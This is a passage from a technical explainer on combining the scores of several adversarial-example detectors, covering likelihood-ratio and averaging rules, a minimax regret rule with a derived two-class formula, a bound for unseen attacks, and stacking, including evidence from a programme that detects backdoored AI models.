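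z = Σzᵢ − (n − 1) log[π / (1 − π)]

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived the equivalent correction for any number of classes.

Suppose a developer recalibrates the detectors in pool A for a system where 1% of inputs are adversarial. The same evidence now gives scores of 0.008, 0.008, 0.008 and 0.50. Multiplying their odds gives a combined probability below one in a million. Removing the three extra copies of the prior from that product gives 0.354, the same as applying the likelihood ratio of 54.2 to prior odds of 1 to 99.

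A detector with no information about an input should return the prior probability of an attack, which is 0.01 here. If it returned 0.50 instead, the pool would count this as a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of an attack.

If the pool of detectors is fixed, the correction is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking or the AUROC. It matters when the defender treats the combined score as a probability or compares it with a fixed threshold such as 0.5. It also affects the ranking if some detectors do not return a score for every input.

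### Correlated detectors

Multiplying likelihood ratios counts shared evidence more than once. Suppose the first three detectors in pool B are copies of the same program. Their scores are a single piece of evidence, so the correct combined ratio is 9/11 × 11/9 = 1, which is a probability of 0.500. Treating the copies as independent gives 0.401. Four copies of a detector that scores an input at 0.90 should give a combined probability of 0.90, but multiplying their ratios gives 0.9998.

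The effect of partial correlation is simple in an idealised case where the measurements of all n detectors follow the same bell curve for natural inputs and the same curve, shifted by a fixed amount, for adversarial ones. If every pair of detectors has correlation ρ within each class, the correct log-likelihood ratio is the sum of the detectors' separate log-likelihood ratios divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For four detectors with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, and the result for pool A falls from 0.982 to 0.832. As the correlation approaches 1, the divisor approaches 4 and the rule becomes the mean log-odds.

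Correlations in real pools are less regular. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1991), in *On distributed detection with correlated local detectors*, extended Chair and Varshney's weighted vote to correlated verdicts. Their rule requires the correlations among every pair of detectors, every group of three, and so on up to the whole pool, measured separately for natural and adversarial inputs. Four detectors require 22 correlations, and ten require 2,026. If all the correlations are zero, the rule reduces to the original weighted vote.

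The four small networks of Granese and colleagues probably make correlated errors, because they all take the same classifier's outputs as input. Detectors that use different kinds of evidence should make less correlated errors. Kittler and colleagues checked this for a system that verified people's identities from a frontal photograph, a profile photograph and a voice recording. Measurements from the same source were often strongly correlated, while those from different sources were much less so.

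However, uncertainty about the type of attack can make detectors dependent even if they share no inputs. Suppose half the attacks are type X and half are type Y. Detector 1 flags 90% of X and 10% of Y, detector 2 does the reverse, and both flag 10% of natural inputs. Their verdicts are independent within each type of attack and among natural inputs.

| Verdicts | Likelihood ratio if treated as independent | True likelihood ratio |
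|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 25 | 9 |
| Only detector 1 flags | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Neither flags | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Each detector flags half of all attacks, and each flag has a ratio of 5, so multiplying the ratios gives 5 × 5 = 25 when both flag. But each detector usually misses the attacks that the other catches. When detectors catch different attacks like this, multiplying their ratios gives too much weight to agreement and too little to a single flag.

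### Averages, the maximum and the median

The **mean log-odds** rule suits detectors that all estimate the same log-odds from the same evidence, with errors that tend to cancel out. It understates independent evidence. Four independent scores of 0.90 should combine to 0.9998, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.90. For a fixed pool of n detectors, the sum of the log-odds is n times the mean, so the two rules rank inputs in the same order and differ only in how confident the combined score is.

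One extreme score can dominate either rule, and a score of exactly 0 overrides any other scores below 1. Small errors in scores near 0 or 1 can also change the result a lot. If the score of 0.02 in pool C were 0.01, the sum rule's result would fall from 0.575 to 0.401. If it were 0.03, the result would rise to 0.672. The mean score would stay between 0.475 and 0.480.

**Mean score.** Averaging is right if one detector's score is the true probability and each detector is equally likely to be the correct one. Averaging fails when uninformative detectors dilute a strong score. Adding seven more scores of 0.45 to pool A would lower the mean from 0.585 to 0.499, so a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag the input.

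Kittler and colleagues also showed that averaging scores approximates multiplying independent evidence when the scores are close to the prior. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of a score s near 0.5 are about 4(s − 0.5), so adding log-odds is nearly the same as adding scores. This is why the mean score and the mean log-odds both give 0.475 for pool B. For a score of 0.99, the approximation gives log-odds of 1.96 instead of 4.60, so averaging discards more than half of the strongest evidence in pools A and C.

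With only two detectors and a threshold of 0.5, averaging the scores and averaging their log-odds give the same verdict. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved this for arithmetic and geometric means in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*. The product s₁s₂ is greater than (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) exactly when s₁ + s₂ is greater than 1. The two methods can still rank inputs differently. An input with scores of 0.99 and 0.45 has a lower mean score than one with two scores of 0.80 (0.72 against 0.80), but a higher mean log-odds (0.90 against 0.80 when converted back to probabilities).

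**Maximum.** At any threshold, the maximum score flags the same inputs as an alarm raised when any detector passes that threshold, but it also provides a score for ranking inputs. It is a suitable choice if no detector gives natural inputs high scores. One overconfident detector can make it unreliable. Low scores from the other detectors have no effect on it, so pools A and C both get 0.99.

The median protects against a minority of badly wrong scores, but it also ignores a correct score when only one detector recognises an attack, as might be the case in pool A.

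### How the rules compare in practice

Kittler and colleagues tested most of these rules in 1998 on two recognition tasks without any attacks. For the identity system with three sources, they measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. The other task was recognising 2,213 handwritten digits with four classifiers. The minimum rule scores each class by the lowest probability that any classifier gives it.

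| Rule | Identity: equal error rate | Digits: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Mean score | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Majority vote | Not tested | 97.96% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.69% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.93% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.00% |

The mean score beat the best single classifier on both tasks, but its lead over some other rules was small. On the digits, it made 43 errors and the majority vote about 45. The face tests in the identity system included only 37 genuine users, so one wrong rejection changes the false-rejection rate by 2.7 percentage points. The difference between 0.7% and 1.4% is therefore weak evidence. The maximum had an error rate of 12.2%, the same as the worst single source, the frontal photograph.

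Kittler and colleagues attribute the mean's success to its tolerance of errors in the scores. A small error e in a score s changes the product of the scores by a fraction e/s, but changes their sum by only e divided by the sum. An error of 0.01 in a score of 0.02 therefore changes the product by half, but the sum of the scores in pool C by only 0.5%.

The product did poorly on the digits partly because one of the four classifiers gave every digit a probability of zero when an image matched none of its stored patterns. It had no information about such an image, but its zeros made the product zero for every digit, regardless of the other three classifiers' outputs.

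Multiplication did better in other experiments. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found that the mean, median and product all performed well, with the product best for linear classifiers. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (2013) cites a study of guitar chords in which the product beat the sum and a study of identity verification in which the sum did better. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to combining classifiers whose performance is unknown, which is the situation a defender faces when a new attack appears.

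Even with the mean score, at least one of the four classifiers had given the right answer in 30 of the 43 errors on the digits.

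## The minimax rule, from its objective to a single score

An average gives every detector the same weight on every input, so the other scores can outweigh the only correct one. The minimax rule of Granese and colleagues sets new weights for each input. It sets them to minimize the loss the combined score would incur if the detector farthest from it were right.

The minimax rule is meant for a defender who can use only the list of detector scores for the input at hand. In the setting that Granese and colleagues describe in the 2024 version, a third party supplies trained detectors, and the defender cannot retrain them, collect new images or change the classifier. The defender also does not know which of several attack strategies the attacker has picked.

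### The worst-case objective

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores of the n detectors for one input, and let q be the combined score. The log-loss is −log q if the input is adversarial and −log(1 − q) if it is natural. Logarithms in this section are natural, so losses are in nats. A combined score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105 on an adversarial input and 2.303 on a natural one.

The defender does not know which of the two charges applies. If detector i's score were the true probability that the input is adversarial, the expected log-loss would be the cross-entropy

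C(sᵢ, q) = −sᵢ log q − (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − q)

Each detector gives a different value of C. Granese and colleagues start from the largest of these values and look for the q that makes it as small as possible:

minimise over q: maxᵢ C(sᵢ, q)

The combined score can be any number from 0 to 1 and need not match any detector's score.

### Splitting off a constant

Cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities:

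C(sᵢ, q) = H(sᵢ) + D(sᵢ ‖ q)

H is the binary entropy, H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s). It is the loss that would remain even if the combined score equalled the detector's score. It is zero for scores of 0 and 1 and peaks at log 2, about 0.693, for a score of 0.5.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(s ‖ q) = s log(s / q) + (1 − s) log[(1 − s) / (1 − q)]

This is the regret, the extra log-loss from using q when s is the truth. It is zero if q equals s and positive otherwise.

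Both versions of the paper call the original objective "not tractable computationally" and replace it with an upper bound. The largest value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the largest values, so

maxᵢ C(sᵢ, q) ≤ maxᵢ H(sᵢ) + maxᵢ D(sᵢ ‖ q)

The entropy part depends only on the detectors' scores, so changing q cannot affect it. What remains is to minimise the largest regret.

The table shows the regrets for pool A, which has three scores of 0.45 and one of 0.99, under four possible combined scores.

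| Combined score | Regret if 0.45 is right | Regret if 0.99 is right | Largest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (no information) | 0.005 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| 0.585 (mean score) | 0.037 | 0.484 | 0.725 |
| 0.763 (minimax rule) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.914 |
| 0.982 (sum of log-likelihood ratios) | 1.526 | 0.002 | 2.214 |

The mean score has low regret if the three nearly neutral detectors are right but high regret if the fourth is. Adding log-likelihood ratios has the opposite problem. The minimax rule makes the two regrets equal at 0.226, and any other combined score would make one of them larger.

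### From the worst detector to a weighted mixture

The next step replaces "the worst detector" with a set of weights. Let w₁, …, wₙ be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A weighted average of the regrets cannot exceed the largest regret, and it equals the largest regret when all the weight is on the worst detector. The problem therefore becomes a game in which the defender picks q to make the average small and an opponent picks the weights to make it large:

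min over q, max over w: Σ wᵢ D(sᵢ ‖ q)

Here the defender moves first, but the solution is easier to find if the opponent does, because the defender then faces fixed weights. Granese and colleagues justify swapping the order with von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which applies because the average regret is linear in the weights and convex in q.

Regret becomes infinite if q is 0 or 1 and some detector's score is not, so the usual theorem can't be applied directly. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) notes this problem and proves that the exchange still holds for any finite set of outcomes. A detector has two outcomes, adversarial and natural, so the derivation is valid.

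With fixed weights, the defender's best reply is the weighted average of the scores, s̄ = Σ wᵢsᵢ. This follows from the identity

Σ wᵢ D(sᵢ ‖ q) = Σ wᵢ D(sᵢ ‖ s̄) + D(s̄ ‖ q)

Only D(s̄ ‖ q) depends on q, and it is zero when q = s̄. The remaining sum is the mutual information, which can also be written as

I(w) = H(s̄) − Σ wᵢ H(sᵢ)

Suppose we pick a detector at random according to the weights, then draw a label, adversarial or natural, with the probability given by that detector's score. Mutual information is how much seeing the label reduces our uncertainty, on average, about which detector we picked. It is zero if all the scores are the same.

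The opponent chooses the weights that make I(w) as large as possible, and the combined score is the mixture with those weights:

q* = Σ wᵢ* sᵢ

In pool A, the score of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.58, and the three scores of 0.45 can split the other 0.42 in any way. The maximum mutual information is 0.226, the same as the regret in the table.

An imagined opponent chooses these weights to make the regret large, so detectors whose scores are far apart get more weight. The weights don't depend on a detector's past accuracy, so they don't measure how much it can be trusted. The same detector can get most of the weight on one image and none on the next.

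This problem is equivalent to finding the capacity of a communication channel. A channel turns each input symbol into an output symbol with certain probabilities, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. Here, the inputs are the detectors in the pool and the outputs are the two labels. Kumar and Manolakos (2012), in *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e*, describe capacity as the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the channel's output distributions, with divergence in place of ordinary distance. The minimax score is the centre of that ball. They credit the result to Gallager and Ryabko, whose work came long before anyone applied it to adversarial examples.

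### What the guarantee covers

The derivation treats each detector's score in turn as the true probability that the input is adversarial, and the rule limits the regret measured against those scores. It does not use the input's actual label. If one of the detectors gives the true probability, the combined score's expected log-loss exceeds that detector's by at most the minimax regret. The guarantee does not limit the loss when every detector's score differs from the true probability.

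Suppose two detectors score an attacked image at 0.02 and two score it at 0.03. The minimax score is 0.025. The largest regret is below 0.001, which is almost perfect by the rule's own standard, but the attack goes undetected.

Granese and colleagues partly address this by assuming that every attack strategy has at least one effective detector, which they define as one that separates that attack from natural inputs with high accuracy. This rules out the case where every detector always misses. However, if an effective detector scores an image at 0.99 and another scores it at 0.01, the minimax score is exactly 0.5.

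The guarantee is also weakest when the detectors disagree most. A defender who ignored the pool and always answered 0.5 would never have a regret above 0.693, and the largest regret would be 0.637 in both pool A and pool C. The minimax rule lowers this to 0.226 in pool A, where no detector confidently contradicts the strong score, but only to 0.616 in pool C, which includes scores of 0.02 and 0.99.

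"Optimal" in the paper's title means optimal for this regret problem. Such a rule need not make the fewest detection errors, and a low regret bound does not by itself imply a high AUROC, so experiments are needed to measure how well the rule detects attacks.

### A formula for two classes

Granese and colleagues find the weights numerically, but the combined score has an exact formula because there are only two classes. That formula and the other two-class results below are derived here from the papers' equations and don't appear in either version of the paper.

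Let a be the pool's lowest score and b its highest, with a < b. For a fixed q, the regret D(s ‖ q) is convex in s, equals zero at s = q, and rises in both directions. The largest regret in the pool therefore always occurs at a or b, and the scores in between don't affect it.

Now let q move from a towards b. The regret for a rises from zero, and the regret for b falls to zero. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. To find that point, write the regret as

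D(s ‖ q) = −H(s) − s · logit(q) − log(1 − q)

where logit(q) is the log-odds of the combined score. Setting D(a ‖ q) equal to D(b ‖ q) cancels log(1 − q) and leaves

**logit(q) = [H(a) − H(b)] / (b − a)**

If all the scores are the same, q is that score.

For pool A, H(0.45) is 0.688 and H(0.99) is 0.056. Dividing their difference, 0.632, by 0.54 gives log-odds of 1.171, which is a probability of 0.763. The same calculation gives the scores for the other two pools.

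| Pool | Lowest score | Highest score | logit(q) | Minimax score | Weight on highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.171 | 0.763 | 0.580 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.043 | 0.511 | 0.506 |

The formula can also be seen on the graph of H, an arch that rises from zero at a score of 0 to its top at 0.5 and falls back to zero at 1. The slope of the arch at q is −logit(q), so the formula gives the point where the tangent is parallel to the chord, the straight line joining the points on the arch above a and b. The arch curves the same way throughout, so there is exactly one such point, and it lies between a and b. In pool B, the chord is horizontal, so the tangent point is the top of the arch. In pool A, the chord slopes steeply down to the right, so the tangent point is well to the right of the top.

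Results on channel capacity confirm both parts of this argument. *Intrinsic Capacity* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) shows that some optimal choice of weights uses only the inputs whose mixtures can reproduce all the others. With two possible outputs, each input is a single number between 0 and 1, so the lowest and highest are enough. The paper also gives the condition for an optimum: every input with positive weight has the same divergence from the mixture, and no other input has a larger one. *Binomial Channel* (2024) cites Witsenhausen's more general result that a channel whose output is a count from 0 to n needs at most n + 1 inputs to reach capacity. For n = 1, that is two inputs, even if every score from 0 to 1 is available.

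The formula was already known in different notation. Cowell (2017), in *On the Computation of the Shannon Capacity of a Discrete Channel*, traces the capacity of a two-input, two-output channel to a general method by Muroga in 1952, which Silverman applied to this case in 1955. *Efficient accessible bounds to the classical capacity of quantum channels* (2019) gives the best input probabilities in terms of a number z. If we substitute a for one error probability and 1 − b for the other, z equals q / (1 − q), the odds of the minimax score.

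### What dependence on the extremes implies

Duplicating a detector does not change the minimax score, because the lowest and highest scores stay the same. If a detector scores an input at 0.90, four copies of it also give 0.90, as they should. Adding neutral detectors does not dilute a strong score either, as long as the pool already contains an equally low score. For example, adding seven more scores of 0.45 to pool A dilutes the mean score but leaves the minimax score at 0.763.

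The rule's drawback is that it does not account for how many detectors agree. Four independent scores of 0.90 give only 0.90. If nine detectors score an image at 0.95 and one scores it at 0.05, the result is 0.5, the same as with one score of 0.95 and one of 0.05.

**Closeness to the midpoint.** Kumar and Manolakos proved that when a channel has two different inputs, the optimal weight on each lies strictly between 1/e and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.37 and 0.63. Applied to a pool, this means that the minimax score always differs from the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores by less than 13.3% of the gap between them.

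| Lowest score | Highest score | Midpoint | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.720 | 0.763 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.778 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.952 |

The minimax score leans towards whichever extreme is more confident, meaning farther from 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.5, the rule flags the same inputs as a plain average of the lowest and highest scores, because the minimax score is above 0.5 exactly when H(a) is greater than H(b), which happens exactly when a + b is greater than 1. For a pool of two detectors, the rule also gives the same verdicts as the mean score and the mean log-odds.

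At other thresholds, the minimax score's lean away from the midpoint can change the decision. Scores of 0.70 and 0.76 have a midpoint and a minimax score of 0.730. Pool A has a lower midpoint, 0.720, but a higher minimax score, 0.763. The two methods therefore rank these inputs in opposite orders, and their AUROCs can differ.

**The influence of one detector.** Raising either the highest or the lowest detector score always raises the minimax score. If any detector gives a score of at least 0.99, the combined score cannot fall below 0.486, whatever the others give. If any detector gives 0.01 or less, the combined score cannot rise above 0.514. A small change in the threshold can therefore change which decision a single detector can force. With a threshold of 0.48, one score of 0.99 is enough to flag an input, while with a threshold of 0.52, one score of 0.01 is enough to pass it.

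The minimax rule limits the damage from an extreme error better than multiplying likelihood ratios does. A mistaken score of exactly 0 makes a product of odds zero, but the minimax score can still be as high as 0.5. However, a single faulty or deliberately corrupted detector can affect the minimax score much more than the median. Adding a fifth detector with a score of 0.02 to pool A leaves the median at 0.45 but lowers the minimax score from 0.763 to 0.511.

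This may explain why the pool did slightly worse than its best member against one PGD attack in the 2023 tests. The detector trained on Gini attacks missed all of those images, so it scored them all on the "natural" side. With a threshold of 0.5, the pool catches such an image only if the highest detector score is farther above 0.5 than the lowest is below it. The rule itself would therefore cause some misses, even with perfect optimisation. The researchers did not test this explanation.

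**Sensitivity to scale.** The minimax rule depends heavily on calibration because overconfident detectors tend to supply the extreme scores. Earlier, dividing one detector's log-odds by three reversed how the average ranked two images. It also reverses their minimax ranking. The adversarial image scores 0.62 and the natural one 0.55 before the change, but they score 0.49 and 0.58 after it.

Adding a detector to the pool can lower the lowest score or raise the highest, so the gap between them never narrows. A new specialist helps on attacks that the other detectors score low, provided it scores natural images low too. If it sometimes gives natural images high scores, their combined scores rise as well. If it gives unfamiliar attacks scores near 0, it lowers the combined scores of attacks that the pool already detected. The benefit of a larger pool therefore depends on the new detector's most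 confident mistakes.

### The original objective has a solution too

The cross-entropy objective that the papers set aside is also easy to solve with two classes. For a fixed q, the cross-entropy C(s, q) is a straight line in s, so its largest value is again at a or b. The lowest score gives the largest loss if q is above 0.5, because the line slopes down, and the highest score gives it if q is below 0.5. At q = 0.5, every score gives a loss of 0.693.

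Suppose the pool has scores on both sides of 0.5. If q moves above 0.5, the lowest score determines the loss, and q is now farther from that score, so the loss rises above 0.693. The loss also rises if q moves below 0.5, where the highest score determines it. The best choice is therefore 0.5. If all the scores are above 0.5, the best choice is the lowest of them, and if all are below 0.5, it is the highest. In every case, **the solution is the point between a and b nearest to 0.5**.

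This is an instance of a principle in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, which links the smallest worst-case log-loss to the allowed distribution with the greatest entropy. Here the allowed probabilities run from a to b, and the one closest to 0.5 has the greatest entropy.

Such a rule would make a poor detector. It gives 0.5 to pools A, B and C and to every other input on which the detectors' verdicts differ. For example, an input whose lowest score is 0.01 and whose highest is 0.51 gets 0.5 under the original objective, the same as pool A, so no threshold can separate the two. The minimax regret rule gives that input 0.219 and pool A 0.763.

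Minimising the upper bound therefore gives a different answer from minimising the original objective, so the bound is more than a computational shortcut. In pool A, the minimax regret score of 0.763 has a largest cross-entropy of 0.914, which is worse than the 0.693 for a score of 0.5. The rule does not approximate the original objective well, but it is useful because regret excludes the loss that a neutral detector would incur under any combined score. Cross-entropy includes that loss, so detectors with scores near 0.5 keep the combined score near 0.5 as well.

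### Finding the weights numerically

In the 2023 version, Granese and colleagues maximised the mutual information with Sequential Least Squares Programming (SLSQP), a general-purpose optimiser from the SciPy library. It improves the weights step by step while keeping their sum at 1. They started all four weights at 0.25 and kept the default settings. Mutual information is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global one, and it is enough that SLSQP searches only near its current position. The remaining risk is that it stops too early, and the researchers acknowledged that some inputs might need different stopping settings.

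The 2024 version uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a method designed to compute channel capacity. It also starts from equal weights and repeats two steps. Let qₖ(z) be the probability that detector k gives to label z, where z is 1 for adversarial and 0 for natural. The algorithm first calculates each detector's share of the mixture for each label:

rₖ(z) = wₖ qₖ(z) / Σⱼ wⱼ qⱼ(z)

It then sets the new weight of detector k in proportion to

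rₖ(0)^(1 − sₖ) × rₖ(1)^(sₖ)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Multiplying this out gives a simpler description of the update:

new wₖ ∝ wₖ × exp[D(sₖ ‖ q)]

In each round, the algorithm calculates the current mixture q, then increases the relative weight of the detectors with the largest regret. This moves the mixture closer to their scores and reduces their regret in the next round.

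For pool A, the equal starting weights give the mean score, 0.585. The first three rounds raise the score to 0.635, 0.677 and 0.708, and after ten rounds it is 0.761, close to the exact answer of 0.763. If the algorithm stopped after two or three rounds, the result would be between the mean and the minimax score, and copies of a detector would still affect it through the starting weights.

Changing the algorithm made the method much faster. Granese and colleagues report the following times, measured for both versions on the same models of processor and graphics card.

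| Method | One attack | Thirteen simultaneous attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax rule with SLSQP (2023) | 1 min 35 s | About 21 min |
| Minimax rule with Blahut–Arimoto (2024) | 5 s | About 65 s |
| NSS | 20 s | About 4 min |

The rule went from nearly five times slower than NSS to four times faster. These figures exclude training, which took 1 hour 45 minutes for each small network and 3.5 minutes for NSS. A defender who already has the detectors can skip this training.

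The two solvers gave almost the same results. For the main CIFAR-10 pool, the AUROCs in the two versions differ by at most 0.3 percentage points in any attack group. This suggests that SLSQP's stopping settings had little effect on the overall results, although they could have affected individual images.

With two classes, neither solver is necessary. For each image, the formula needs only the lowest and highest scores, two entropies and one division, and it has no starting weights or stopping settings. An iterative solver would be useful with three or more classes, for example if the detectors also identified the type of attack, because the lowest and highest scores would no longer be enough to determine the answer.

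### A bound for attacks that no detector has seen

The assumption of one effective detector per attack fails when a new attack appears. For this case, Granese and colleagues adapt a 2010 result by Ben-David and colleagues on classifiers that face different data from what they trained on. The bound is

new error ≤ known error + d + label disagreement

- The known error is the share of inputs that the combined detector misjudges when the inputs are natural images and attacks of the kinds its members trained on.
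- The new error is the same share when the attacks come from the new strategy.
- The distance d compares the images that the known attacks produce with those that the new attack produces. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of images, so it runs from 0 to 2.
- The label disagreement is how often the correct answer for the same image, natural or adversarial, would differ between the two situations. It is zero if the definition of an adversarial input stays the same.

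Suppose the combined detector misjudges 5% of inputs with known attacks, the labels agree, and d is 0.1. The bound then limits the error on the new attack to 15%. If d is 0.95 or more, the bound is at least 100%, so it provides no information.

The proof has two parts, because the two error rates can differ through the correct labels or through the images. Label disagreement accounts for the difference in labels. The part about images uses the set of all images that the detector gets wrong under the new labels. The new attack may produce images in this set more often than the known attacks do, but d accounts for this difference because it is defined over all possible sets.

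That generality makes d very hard to measure. To estimate it, the defender would need samples from the new attack, which by assumption nobody has seen. Even having samples would not solve the problem, because the definition allows any set of images, including the set of images sampled from one attack. If the two samples have no image in common, this set contains all of one sample and none of the other, so the estimated distance is 2 however similar the attacks are. Considering only sets that a particular family of classifiers can pick out would avoid this problem, but would give a different and possibly smaller distance.

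Showing that d is large is easier, because any detector that reacts differently to two attacks gives a lower limit on d. The detector trained on Gini attacks missed one Fisher–Rao attack completely. If it flagged 90% of the images from a Gini attack, the distance between those two attacks would be at least 1.8, and the bound would be useless. The bound is therefore least informative when attacks differ in the ways that make pooling detectors attractive.

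A more careful version of the same proof gives a tighter limit. Natural images are the same in both situations, so only the attacked inputs, a share p of the total, can cause a difference. If p also stays the same, the error can rise by at most p × d / 2 instead of d. With half of the inputs attacked, a distance of 1.8 adds at most 45 percentage points to the error. The maximum distance of 2 adds at most 50, which corresponds to a detector that caught every known attack and misses every new one.

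Both versions of the bound apply to any detector with a yes-or-no output, because the proof does not use the minimax weights. The mean score, the maximum or NSS on its own would each have the same kind of guarantee, with its own known error. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer the minimax rule to another combining rule when the attack is new.

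## Rules and thresholds fitted to data

The fixed rules and the minimax rule use only the scores for the current input. A defender who also has example inputs can fit the combining rule to them. With labelled natural and adversarial examples, the defender can learn how much weight to give each detector. With only natural examples, the defender can't learn these weights but can still set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

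### Stacking

In stacking, a second model takes the detectors' scores as its input and learns from labelled examples how to combine them. A common choice is logistic regression:

logit(q) = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here q is the combined score and zᵢ is the log-odds of detector i's score. Training picks the intercept b and the weights wᵢ that make the correct labels most probable. The formula gives the sum of log-likelihood ratios when every weight is 1 and b is suitably chosen, and the mean log-odds when every weight is 1/n and b is zero. Fitting can also find values in between. In the idealised case of four detectors with a correlation of 0.5, the correct weight is 0.4 for each, and a regression with enough examples would find it without anyone measuring the correlation. The regression can also give an overconfident detector less weight.

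Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, applied this idea to adversarial examples. Their system, ENAD, pools three detectors that examine a classifier's hidden layers:

- LID uses the distances from an image's features to those of its nearest neighbours among natural images.
- The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance to the typical features of a class.
- A one-class support vector machine (OCSVM) learns a boundary around the features of natural images.

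ENAD takes a raw measurement from each of three detectors in each of four layers and combines all twelve with a logistic regression. The labelled examples used to fit it were one third adversarial, one third natural, and one third images with harmless random noise, which it had to learn not to flag. The regression's intercept reflects that mix, so ENAD's scores would be too high where attacks are rarer.

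Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD on two networks, three image datasets and four attacks, for 24 settings in total. They fitted the regression separately for each setting, using examples of the attack they then tested. ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 settings, including one tie. Against FGSM, ENAD had little room to improve on its best member, whose AUROC already exceeded 99%. Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, ENAD beat its best member by 0.4 to 4.1 percentage points, averaging 1.8.

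### When the attack changes

Craighero and colleagues then fitted everything on FGSM and tested on the other three attacks. ENAD had the highest AUROC in only 7 of the 18 settings. OCSVM on its own was best in nine and the Mahalanobis detector in two. The worst case was BIM on one of the two networks, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes:

| Detector | AUROC, fitted on BIM | AUROC, fitted on FGSM |
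|---|---|---|
| LID | 98.1% | 31.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| OCSVM | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| ENAD | 99.5% | 60.3% |

LID's measurements can clearly separate BIM attacks from other images, reaching 98.1% with the right weights, but the weights that suited FGSM made LID worse than guessing on BIM. On this network, the middle layers were the most informative about FGSM and the last layer about BIM, so a regression fitted on FGSM probably relied on the wrong layers for BIM. ENAD, which includes LID, had the same problem even though its other two detectors still worked well.

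A regression can overfit to the attacks in its training data, and more examples of the same attacks would not fix this. Suppose detector 1 recognises every attack in the training data and detector 2 is nearly neutral on them. The regression might give the detectors' log-odds weights of 1.2 and 0.1, with no intercept, because nothing in the training data depends on detector 2. If a new attack then gets 0.30 from detector 1 and 0.99 from detector 2, the combined score is 0.36 and the attack passes. The plain average, 0.645, would have flagged it.

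### Stacks that fit better than they generalise

The largest test of stacking comes from a related problem, detecting tampered models rather than altered inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. Each TrojAI detector examines a whole AI model and gives the probability that someone has planted a hidden backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The results are therefore evidence about stacking in general, not about how well any pool detects adversarial examples.

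Research teams submitted detectors in successive rounds, and the evaluators fitted two second-stage models to the confidences from rounds 1 to 9. These were LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes some weights to exactly zero, and a regression version of the support vector machine (SVM). The pools contained 5 to 20 detectors. The table gives the average log-loss (lower is better) on the AI models used for fitting and on a separate holdout set. Always answering 0.5 would give a log-loss of 0.693.

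| Round | Best single detector, holdout | LASSO, fitting data | LASSO, holdout | SVM, fitting data | SVM, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.267 | 0.716 | 0.266 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.337 |
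| 7 | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 0.391 | 0.330 | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.605 |

On the fitting data, one of the two stacks beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. On the holdout data, that happened in only five. Twice, a stack did worse than a constant answer of 0.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the stacks, because the table's best individual detector was chosen by its result on the holdout data. However, choosing it by its result on the fitting data still gives five out of nine.

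Reese and colleagues suspect overfitting, made worse by the similarity between detectors. Many submissions were revisions of the same team's earlier work, and the average correlation between two detectors' confidences ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds. Information about the fitting data also leaked into the pool, because teams could see their overall results on that data and adjust their next submission, and only detectors that did well on it could join. The stacks therefore learned from confidences that were probably a little better than those the same detectors would produce on new models.

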